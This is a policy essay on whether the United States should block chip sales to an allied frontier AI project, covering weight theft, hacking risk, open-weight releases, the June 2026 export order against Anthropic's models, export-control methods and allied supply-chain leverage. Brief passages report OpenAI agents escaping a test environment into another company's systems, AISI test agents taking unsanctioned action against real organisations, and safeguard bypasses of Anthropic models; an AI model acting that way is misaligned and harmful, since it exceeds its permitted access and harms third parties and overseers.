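A ban on chips for very large foreign clusters might cost Nvidia little, but it would still anger allied governments. It makes sense only if a frontier project in an allied country would make the United States less safe. Thieves could steal the project's weights, or the project could spread capabilities that Washington wants to contain. Its progress could also push American labs to rush, and it could take their customers. Some of these dangers are serious, but others are no worse than those Washington already accepts from American and Chinese companies.

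### Theft from a less secure lab

A thief needs to break into only one lab to steal a frontier model, so every new frontier lab adds to the danger. How much it adds depends on its security. Suppose, for illustration, that three American labs each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 27% (1 − 0.9³). Adding a French lab would raise it to 34% if that lab had the same security, or to 49% if its own chance of theft were 30%.

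A new lab might well be less secure than the existing American ones. Leicht would spread the project across several cities and host countries, and his budget pays for "somewhat secure" data centres. Until its clusters were ready, the project would work on rented chips and on government supercomputers that academic researchers use now. It would also hold American secrets from the start, because Leicht wants to hire most of the engineers from American labs for the methods they would bring, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Chinese spies who targeted the project could therefore learn how American companies train their models.

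American officials have reportedly had such worries about a company in an allied country before. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed cited a Wired report that one reason for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was that Anthropic had given a model to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of having ties to China.

But American labs do not set a high standard, as RAND's 2024 assessment showed. In July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even a careful government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Nobody stole any weights in these cases, but they suggest that experience does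 not guarantee safety at an American organisation.

Diversion of chips is a smaller danger than theft of weights. The project would be short of chips and would gain nothing by passing them to China. Inspectors could also count the chips of one famous customer more easily than those of dozens of small cloud companies like Megaspeed.

### Hacking models that Washington cannot switch off

The US government can now contain a dangerous model by giving orders to a few American companies. Earlier this year Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users. A French lab could ignore such an order. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington would face a project planning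 to build "our own Fable", an equivalent of Anthropic's public version of Mythos, beyond American control.

Hacking is the clearest example of how an allied frontier project could endanger the US. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used deceptive prompts to get Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers used the model as customers rather than stealing it, and Anthropic detected them. If they had used a French model instead, American officials would have depended on the French lab to notice the attack and close the accounts.

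The French lab would have good reason to do so, because a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals in Ohio can do the same in Lyon. France and the United States would be more likely to disagree about borderline customers. For example, a French company might want to sell a model with strong hacking capabilities to a Gulf security agency that Washington did not trust.

A project with many members could be harder to restrain than a purely French one. Abecassis and colleagues argue that member states with different interests will find it hard to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. They see this as an advantage because it would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it is a problem if the model is dangerous and the members need to keep it secret.

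### Publishing weights four months behind the frontier

Leicht objected that an allied fast follower's open releases would undercut the American labs' prices and leave American defenders four months before attackers had models of similar strength to the best closed ones. Companies can use that time to find and repair flaws in their software with the closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards.

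Defenders need part of that time just to deliver fixes to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

Chinese companies already publish powerful models, so an allied follower should be judged by how much risk it would add. The most careful public test of one of these models is the July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of earlier open models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

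ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking.

In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

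The July results no longer reflect the best Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the company was unusually frank about how it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publication.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the overall gap between open and closed models. Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI uses its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

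| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open models since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
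| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

The estimates depend heavily on the test, and labs may have private models that are further ahead. Still, defenders already have roughly as little time as Leicht fears before comparable models are published. On Raschka's measure, a French model published four months behind the frontier would have come out about two months after Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stopping the French model would give defenders little extra time unless Chinese companies also stopped publishing their models.

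Hacking could be an exception. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at writing attacks. An allied follower that did its own research would not have that weakness, and it might not trim its model's hacking skills as Moonshot did. Releasing such a model could then shorten the time defenders have to prepare for the most dangerous attacks.

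An allied project that reached the frontier and published its weights immediately would be much more dangerous than a follower, because defenders would have no time to prepare. But a frontier project need not publish its weights, and Abecassis and colleagues assume for illustration that members would license their models. The United States also lets its own companies publish strong models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, when Raschka put it 175 days behind the frontier. A ban on an allied model four months behind would therefore be hard to justify unless tests showed that it was much better at hacking than Ergo.

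Moonshot has also begun to undercut Anthropic on price. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, three fewer than Opus 5.5 and two more than the leading models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI already charged the same as Moonshot for GPT-6.1 Sol.

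Competition from open models has not stopped people from paying for closed ones. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 points to 95.5 in a comparison by SemiAnalysis. The American labs then released better models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model because each new one can do more valuable work. An allied open model would mainly threaten sales to customers who refuse Chinese models, such as ministries, banks and hospitals. Chinese competition has not yet caused this loss, which would be real but commercial.

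### Less time for safety work

A lab that leads by six months can spend three of them testing a new model without losing first place. If an allied project cut the lead to one month, the lab would risk losing first place by running the same tests.

For now, American labs put this pressure on one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had models within five points of each other on the index that Willison cited, so a lab that paused for three months would probably lose its place to another American company. Leicht expects an allied project to take about two years to deploy a frontier model, so it would add little to the pressure before then.

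The project itself might cut corners on safety testing sooner. Leicht expects its original political support to fade and its members to be tempted to leave, and he thinks each six months of delay would be extremely expensive. The "project czars" would warn governments that came too close to slowing the work. A safety team that asked for another two months of tests would then have powerful opponents.

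Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. The partnership they propose would not have to satisfy shareholders, so it could concentrate on trustworthy AI and attract researchers who dislike how American companies work. Those companies would then have to improve their practices to keep their staff. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it at this scale, and Leicht expects that an allied project would have to pay top researchers close to what Meta was offering.

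A second government with a frontier AI project would also make it harder to slow AI development, as Scher and Thiergart's work on verification implies. France, for example, might refuse to pause while its project was behind.

### Lost customers and a smaller lead

A successful project would take customers from American labs even if it never published its weights. Its first buyers would be the member governments and companies that handle sensitive data. Leicht thinks members might also have to push other companies to use its models even when American ones were available. American labs could then lose some of the European revenue that helps pay for their next models. He doubts the project would do as well elsewhere, because Europe has found it harder to build successful software companies than large infrastructure.

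How much losing its strategic lead would hurt the United States depends on how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives, a gap Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If the premium is large and progress is fast, having the only frontier models gives the United States enormous influence, and a French frontier model would remove some of it. For instance, Washington could no longer use access to AI to get its way in a trade dispute with Europe. If the premium is small, the United States has less influence to lose.

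Neither effect would help China catch up with the United States unless the project's secrets leaked. A government may restrict chip exports to protect its companies' sales and its bargaining power with allies, but it would be using a security control for other purposes, and the lost chip sales would offset part of the gain.

### What the United States could gain

An allied project could offer an alternative to Chinese models where American ones are unwelcome. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), regulators and insurers may refuse to let Chinese systems control hospitals, electricity grids or ports at any price. Some customers in these sectors also fear losing access to American models, and a French model would suit them. The best open model from an American company is about three months behind the Chinese leader on Raschka's measure, so there is room for another supplier.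 But a much cheaper project that stays close behind the frontier could fill most of this gap, and Brookings thinks that nearly free Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

The project could also serve as a backup if an attack or accident disabled American labs. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open models to fend off OpenAI's agents in July, a small example of why defenders benefit from having several sources of models. But France and the United States would use the same Nvidia chips from the same Taiwanese factories, so a war over Taiwan would hurt both. The United States would also need France to agree in advance to share its model in an emergency.

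Some supporters see a second democratic frontier lab as a check on concentrated power. Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to keep enough economic and military leverage to stop the United States or China from using superintelligence to crush them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* argues that AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape it. An American president is unlikely to welcome a check on American power, but American citizens might if they worry that a future government or a single company could misuse the best AI. Belfield's joint project would offer a weaker check without creating a second lab.

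Finally, allies would pay for research that the United States could use. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members regularly share their findings, and an agreement could extend this sharing to American safety researchers. The United States would save only a modest amount, because much of the project's budget would be spent repeating what American labs had already done. It would save more if the two sides divided some of the work, such as developing secure chips or better tests for dangerous capabilities.

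### How an ally differs from China

American controls on AI chips exist mainly because of China, so this section compares China with an allied project on the points that make a foreign lab dangerous. The judgements are rough and assume a project led by European governments, which want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's report on their new joint lab.

| | Allied project | Chinese lab |
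|---|---|---|
| Intent | Independence and commercial success | Commercial success, under a government that is a military rival |
| Security | Unproven, but the project could adopt American standards | The Chinese state could probably demand the weights |
| Military use against the US | Very unlikely while the alliance lasts, though spying is possible | Plausible in a conflict |
| Openness to inspection | Probably high if both sides inspect each other | Low, though anyone can test published weights |

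In the Kimi K3 assessment, the evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A friendly government could give them full access months before release and let them inspect the data centres.

Alliances can change, however, and a model's weights remain usable after a change of government. If a hostile leader took power in France, Washington could stop new chip sales but could not take back the model. That is a reason for caution about any foreign frontier lab, though a much weaker one than those that already apply to China.

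### Which risks justify a refusal?

Security standards would deal with most of the risk of theft. The US government could require the project to protect its model weights as well as the best American lab does, keep an accurate count of its chips and vet its staff for links to hostile states. Refusing to export chips would be reasonable if the project rejected these terms, or if American intelligence found that Chinese spies had already infiltrated it.

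Joint evaluation could reduce the danger from hacking and other harmful capabilities. British and American testers have already shown that they can work together, and AISI reports that an international network of evaluators met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. The two sides could test each new frontier model before release, agree on which customers should have the full version, and promise not to publish weights above an agreed level of danger. That promise matters most because neither side could recall published weights. If the project insisted on publishing frontier weights regardless of the test results, Washington would have a strong reason to refuse it chips.

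If the US exported the chips, it would lose its veto over an ally's decisions about frontier AI, even if it attached conditions on security and testing. France could build a secure and well-tested model and still make decisions that Washington disliked. An official could coherently oppose the exports if they believed that one bad decision about AI could kill millions of people and that fewer decision-makers would make fewer mistakes. That official should also want much stricter control of American labs, which already make such decisions.

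The AI race is a reason to refuse an ally chips only if a real slowdown is close and another participant could prevent it. While American companies are racing each other and China is a few months behind, holding back one ally would gain little time. Lost sales are not a security reason to refuse.

France can currently buy chips without a licence, so the US would need either a new rule or a voluntary agreement to set these conditions. It would also have to act before most of the chips were running. The conditions would be easier to enforce if the chips were delivered in stages, with each delivery dependent on a security inspection.

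### If the project would fail anyway

Many experts would say that this discussion assumes too much. Leicht himself does not expect an allied frontier project to happen. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. Brookings doubts that any middle power can match the United States or China across the whole AI industry. It notes that the EU's public funding for gigafactories shrank in 18 months from an ambition of €20 billion to an offer of up to €10 billion.

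If Washington believes an allied frontier project would fail, it has little reason to refuse the chips. Leicht notes that chips are not directly harmful in the way that frontier models can be, so anyone who fears selling them to the project must believe it could succeed. The best remaining reason to block a project expected to fail is that it would tie up scarce chips that American labs could use better.

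An allied project could fail to reach the frontier and still produce something dangerous. Leicht thinks a failed attempt would leave behind "a subsidy-chasing fast-follower". That company might own millions of chips and a model only a few months out of date, which criminals and weaker states would still want to steal. It might also publish the model's weights to attract users who would otherwise choose a better product. Even a government that expects the project to fail should therefore ask for security standards and an agreement on publishing weights, since these would be only a small burden on the project.

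Washington could also check whether its scepticism was justified. Leicht expects a first model within months of the first clusters coming online, and expects it to be a few months behind the frontier. If the chips arrived in stages, American officials could test that model while much of the order was still undelivered.

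## Has the US been willing to cut off allies?

The US would gain influence over an allied project by delivering chips in stages only if it were willing to stop a delivery. It has never stopped chip sales to a close ally because of that ally's own AI work, though no ally has yet tried a project on this scale. In the nearest case, a US export control order in June 2026 left every US ally without Anthropic's two best models for almost three weeks.

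### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

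The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, giving the government's account publicly, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit.

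The government's letter arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

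Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Reuters report on the letter, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

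Lawyers doubted that either ground was enough to justify the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence regulation covers a list of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It also questions whether using a model counts as an export at all, since users get answers to their prompts without seeing the weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, making similar arguments. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether his department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

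The order left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

### Who got access back first

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The French government's cyber defenders therefore could not use Mythos, although a French engineer at an approved American electricity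 company could.

The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. Some observers had attributed the June order to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were also worried about powerful models in general.

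The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced future models and a share of its computing power for testing them.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. The EU had gained access in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it days later. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear how much of this delay was due to Washington and how much to Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, let British evaluators test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

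### Britain asked for an exemption

Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that the request failed. The widely repeated claim that an exemption had "zero chance" comes from a single unnamed source in The Telegraph. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, American officials indicated that they would rather relax the order for every country than exempt one ally.

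The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, three days after the order. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, allied representatives asked Lutnick over dinner about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give friendly countries or companies access to the best American models. They argued that better-equipped allies would be harder for China to hack, but the two sides reached no agreement.

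French president Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist". He said he had urged the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves, and he promised more money for French developers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also warned that France would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider.

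### Deliberate exclusion or accident?

In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, makes the fullest case that the United States was not targeting its allies. He notes that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily from everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, they had no quick legal way to force it. The emergency powers behind most American sanctions require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and no agency can recall AI software as it might recall a drug. Export controls were ready to use, but they restrict foreigners' access and not Americans'. In the 1990s the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans used it freely at home.

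Leicht interprets the order similarly. He thinks officials had domestic cyber security in mind and never seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage". If so, the order provides little evidence about whether Washington would single out an ally's AI project.

Other observers saw a more lasting threat. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the United States was "inaugurating an era" of using its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. The British defence think tank RUSI concluded in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the United States can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described a step towards making such cut-offs normal. RUSI's conclusion holds even if Christakis is right about the motive, because allies lose access whether or not the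 United States intended to cut them off.

The accident theory explains the first letter better than the second. By 26 June officials had had two weeks to think and had heard from Britain and the G7. They could now choose exactly who got Mythos back, and they chose only American organisations, leaving out those in allied countries. The choice may have been innocent, since American agencies know American infrastructure companies best, and the broader controls ended four days later.

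The US could also hurt an allied chip buyer unintentionally. The AI Diffusion Rule put Poland in the middle tier, and the November 2026 rule imposed a licence requirement on Thailand, although both rules were mainly about China. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would cost an allied project at least $100 billion. At that rate, a similar measure that stopped the project's deliveries for eighteen days, the length of the June order, would cost it about $10 billion.

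### Why chips are a different case

In the government's view, Fable could have helped a hacker on the day it came out. Chips are not harmful in themselves, so refusing to sell them to an allied project would depend on a prediction that the project will succeed, which officials would find harder to prove than a security flaw. The dispute would also be harder to end, because an allied project could not remove the objection without giving up its goal, whereas Anthropic could satisfy officials within weeks by training a better filter.

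A chip ban also works more slowly than withdrawing access to a model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos worldwide within hours because they ran on computers it controlled, but chips that Nvidia has already delivered to France would keep running.

In other ways, chips are the easier target. A chip that crosses a border is plainly an export, so a project could not use the main legal argument against the June order. Leicht thinks controlling chips would be "very easy", because the government has the legal powers, one American company supplies nearly all the chips, and other Americans would buy whatever the project could not.

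Leicht also doubts that even this administration would restrict frontier models while freely selling an ally the chips to build its own. It did something close to that in June 2026, when French companies could not use Fable for eighteen days but the government did not stop them from buying Blackwell chips. In November BIS went further and formally removed the worldwide licence requirement that it had not been enforcing. Christakis quotes a former American official who called the overall policy "absurd" because it allowed advanced chips to go to China but stopped Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

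This is only weak evidence that Washington would tolerate an allied frontier project, because no such project existed and officials had no reason to connect the two policies. But it does show that controls on models do not automatically lead to controls on chips.

### Trump's threats over chips

President Trump has made a more direct threat to restrict chip exports to allies. On 25 August 2025 he wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or rules that discriminated against American technology companies would face higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. Britain, France, Italy and Spain all had digital taxes. Four days earlier, the EU had said in a joint trade statement with the United States that it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips.

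This threat is better evidence than the June order that the US is willing to cut off allies, because Trump aimed it at them deliberately and it had nothing to do with security. But he has not carried it out, and none of the four countries needs a licence for AI chips today.

Trump was asked about China in a television interview in early November 2025 and said the United States would not let anyone else have the most advanced chips. Taken literally, that would have cut off every ally. No ban followed, and the government approved Blackwell sales to the Gulf soon afterwards, so he was probably speaking loosely about China.

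The State Department has considered discouraging allies from joining rival projects. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter, also described by Brookings, to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that commitment to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Its main target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but it did not name China, and its wording could also cover a joint project between Europe and Canada. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

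Brookings expects the US to react even to a modest joint effort by middle powers. The US could threaten to attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms on which American cloud companies rent out computing power, or use its military relationships to discourage countries from joining. Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI for robots and factories, already faces this risk because it plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

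Trump has not yet turned his threats into rules for close allies. The Commerce Department came closest with its March 2026 draft, which it withdrew. But a government planning four years of chip purchases has to consider what a president might do later, and Trump has shown that he sees chips as leverage in unrelated trade disputes.

### How Washington could stop one project

An allied project needs no licence today, so officials would first have to create a requirement. The Export Control Reform Act gives them broad authority to do so. It allows controls on goods that would add to another country's military potential in a way that harms American security, and controls that significantly further American foreign policy, and neither purpose is limited to adversaries. The Act also makes most decisions made under it hard to challenge in court.

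The table compares four ways to write the control. The timings are rough estimates.

| Method | What it needs in law | Speed | Effect on chips already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to suppliers | A ground in the existing regulations or the Act | Hours or days | None |
| Entity List | A finding against the buyer and a vote by several departments | Weeks | They keep running, but some parts and support need a licence |
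| Cluster-size threshold | A new regulation | Months to write, then immediate | They keep running, but can count towards the limit |
| End-use rule | A new regulation that defines the restricted use | Months to write, then immediate | They may need a licence if their user or use changes |

**Letters to suppliers** are the fastest method, and the department has used them for chips before. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter to stop selling its best chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before it published the general rule. A year later Nvidia disclosed that the government had extended the requirement to some customers elsewhere, including in parts of the Middle East. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters often come before public restrictions on the same buyers.

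BIS can also act without review by other departments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications alongside BIS.

Officials would have difficulty finding a legal ground that fits a civilian lab in France. They could argue that Chinese military intelligence might steal the project's models, or rely again on the section about emerging technologies. Both arguments would stretch the law, as they did in June. A letter also binds only the company that receives it. Since European buyers get many of their chips inside servers from Taiwanese manufacturers, officials would have to write to Nvidia, AMD and those manufacturers.

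Adding a buyer to the Entity List would bind every supplier at once. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide on additions by majority vote. They need specific facts showing that the buyer has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or is at significant risk of doing so. An openly announced plan to build a frontier model would be weak evidence of that. Proof that the buyer had passed chips to China, or had let Chinese spies into its data centres, would be much stronger.

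The US has put companies from friendly countries on its Entity List before. In November 2021 it added the Israeli firm NSO Group because foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and officials. The case somewhat resembles an allied lab selling a model with strong hacking capabilities, since Israel is a close partner and NSO sold a hacking tool. But NSO was a private company whose customers had already misused its product, while a French project would be partly state-owned and might not have released anything yet.

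A listing would also be a public insult, because the project would appear beside Chinese and Russian arms suppliers. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

BIS could require a licence for any foreign cluster above a set size, say 500,000 Blackwell-class chips. It would not have to accuse an allied project of anything, and ordinary allied buyers would notice no change. If the rule counted linked sites together, the project could not avoid it by spreading its chips across Europe. Chips already installed could count towards the limit, so the project could keep its first 500,000 but would need a licence for the rest.

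The threshold would also apply to American companies with very large sites abroad, such as the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. BIS could exempt them, as its November rule does in Southeast Asia and Brazil, but the threshold would then look much more like protection for American labs than a safety measure.

BIS could issue such a rule without taking comments first, but writing it and getting other agencies to agree would still take much longer than sending a letter. The March draft was in its sixth version when the department dropped it.

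BIS could write an end-use rule modelled on its November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. A supplier would need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train a frontier model under foreign control. BIS could easily prove the supplier knew if the project had announced its aim and raised $500 billion for it, but would find it much harder to catch a private company that kept its plans quiet.

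BIS would also have to define a frontier model. A fixed threshold of training computation would soon cover ordinary models as the best ones grew. Tying the threshold to the size of the largest American training runs would solve this, but American labs keep the size of those runs secret, and suppliers could not apply a threshold they did not know.

This is the only one of the four methods that could directly restrict new uses of chips already in Europe. American export rules treat a change of user or use within a foreign country as a transfer that can require a licence. Leicht's project would begin by taking over government supercomputers and buying companies such as Mistral. If BIS wrote the rule broadly enough, the project could need American permission to train its first model on the 13,800 Nvidia chips that Mistral bought for its site near Paris. If the project went ahead without permission,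 BIS could not switch those chips off, but it could punish the project by blocking the next delivery of chips.

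## Could allies make a refusal too costly?

Washington would lose little by blocking the next delivery of chips unless the allies could block something in return. Nvidia depends on allied countries for the machines that print its chips, many of the chemicals used to make them and most of the memory that sits beside each processor. Leicht wants the coalition to threaten to withhold these supplies.

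### What Nvidia needs from allies

ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on leading-edge chips. It makes about 70 of them a year, according to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials. In each machine, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors direct the light onto the silicon. ASML buys parts from about 800 suppliers, according to IAI's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). The German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the laser, are among the hardest to replace.

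| Input | What it is for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Printing the finest patterns | ASML (Netherlands), 100% |
| EUV mirrors | Directing the light | Zeiss (Germany), 100% |
| Immersion DUV machines, an older type | Printing coarser patterns | ASML has most of the market, Nikon (Japan) the rest |
| Photoresist | Coating the silicon so that light can mark it | Mostly Japanese companies |
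| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Feeding data to the processor | Mostly SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), with Micron (US) the main alternative |

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that a few countries also dominate lesser-known steps in chipmaking, such as depositing thin layers of material on the silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron is a major supplier of deposition equipment.

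### Leicht's coercion shield

Under what Leicht calls a "coercion shield", the coalition would warn the US government that if it stopped chip sales to the project, members would restrict supplies of EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. He aims the threat at Nvidia as much as at the government. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue.

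Nvidia could sell the project's chips to other buyers, but it could not replace lost output as easily. Losing 10% of its data-centre production for a quarter would reduce its revenue by about $11 billion at October's rate, roughly what the project would spend with Nvidia in a quarter.

Leicht thinks the shield is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as a weapon, because a whole coalition would back it and Nvidia would suffer directly. The demand is also modest, since Washington would only have to leave existing sales alone. He expects American officials to feel sure of their lead and to tolerate a project they dismiss rather than risk their own supply of chips. He told 80,000 Hours that the leverage only has to last until the project has its chips running. The coalition could also take a friendlier approach and offer to keep expanding its supply of machines and materials, and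 to sell them only to the American side, in return for some of the finished chips.

He still calls the shield "a highly risky bet". Members would commit their best economic leverage to protecting one project and could no longer use it to get access to American models or to play the United States and China against each other. But he thinks that without the shield, the project would collapse under American pressure before it had enough chips to start.

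### Who would run short first?

Suppose the project is buying its 3 million chips evenly over two years, or 125,000 a month, when Washington stops all deliveries. Six months without deliveries would leave it 750,000 chips short. Clusters already running would continue, so a halt would do the most damage near the start, when the project would have little except rented chips and government supercomputers.

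A halt in deliveries of new EUV machines would take much longer to hurt Nvidia, because TSMC would keep using the machines it has. A new machine takes months to install and adjust, and a wafer (the disc of silicon that holds the chips) then spends about three months in the factory, so a missed delivery would reduce chip output after perhaps nine to twelve months. The reduction would also be moderate at first. If factories worldwide have about 350 EUV machines, a year without deliveries would leave them with 17% fewer than planned, and TSMC could protect Nvidia by making fewer phone chips.

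Stopping maintenance would work faster. ASML's engineers work on site in customers' factories, and Dylan explains that they can learn some repairs only through experience, such as rewiring the area around the light source's nozzle. If they left and spare parts stopped arriving, some machines would probably fail within weeks. If South Korea stopped supplying memory, Nvidia's output would fall once stocks ran out, perhaps in one to three months, although Micron would keep supplying its share.

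The table sets out how the dispute might unfold. All the timings are rough estimates.

| Time | Washington and Nvidia | The coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Washington stops deliveries, and Nvidia offers the chips to other buyers | Members announce export restrictions |
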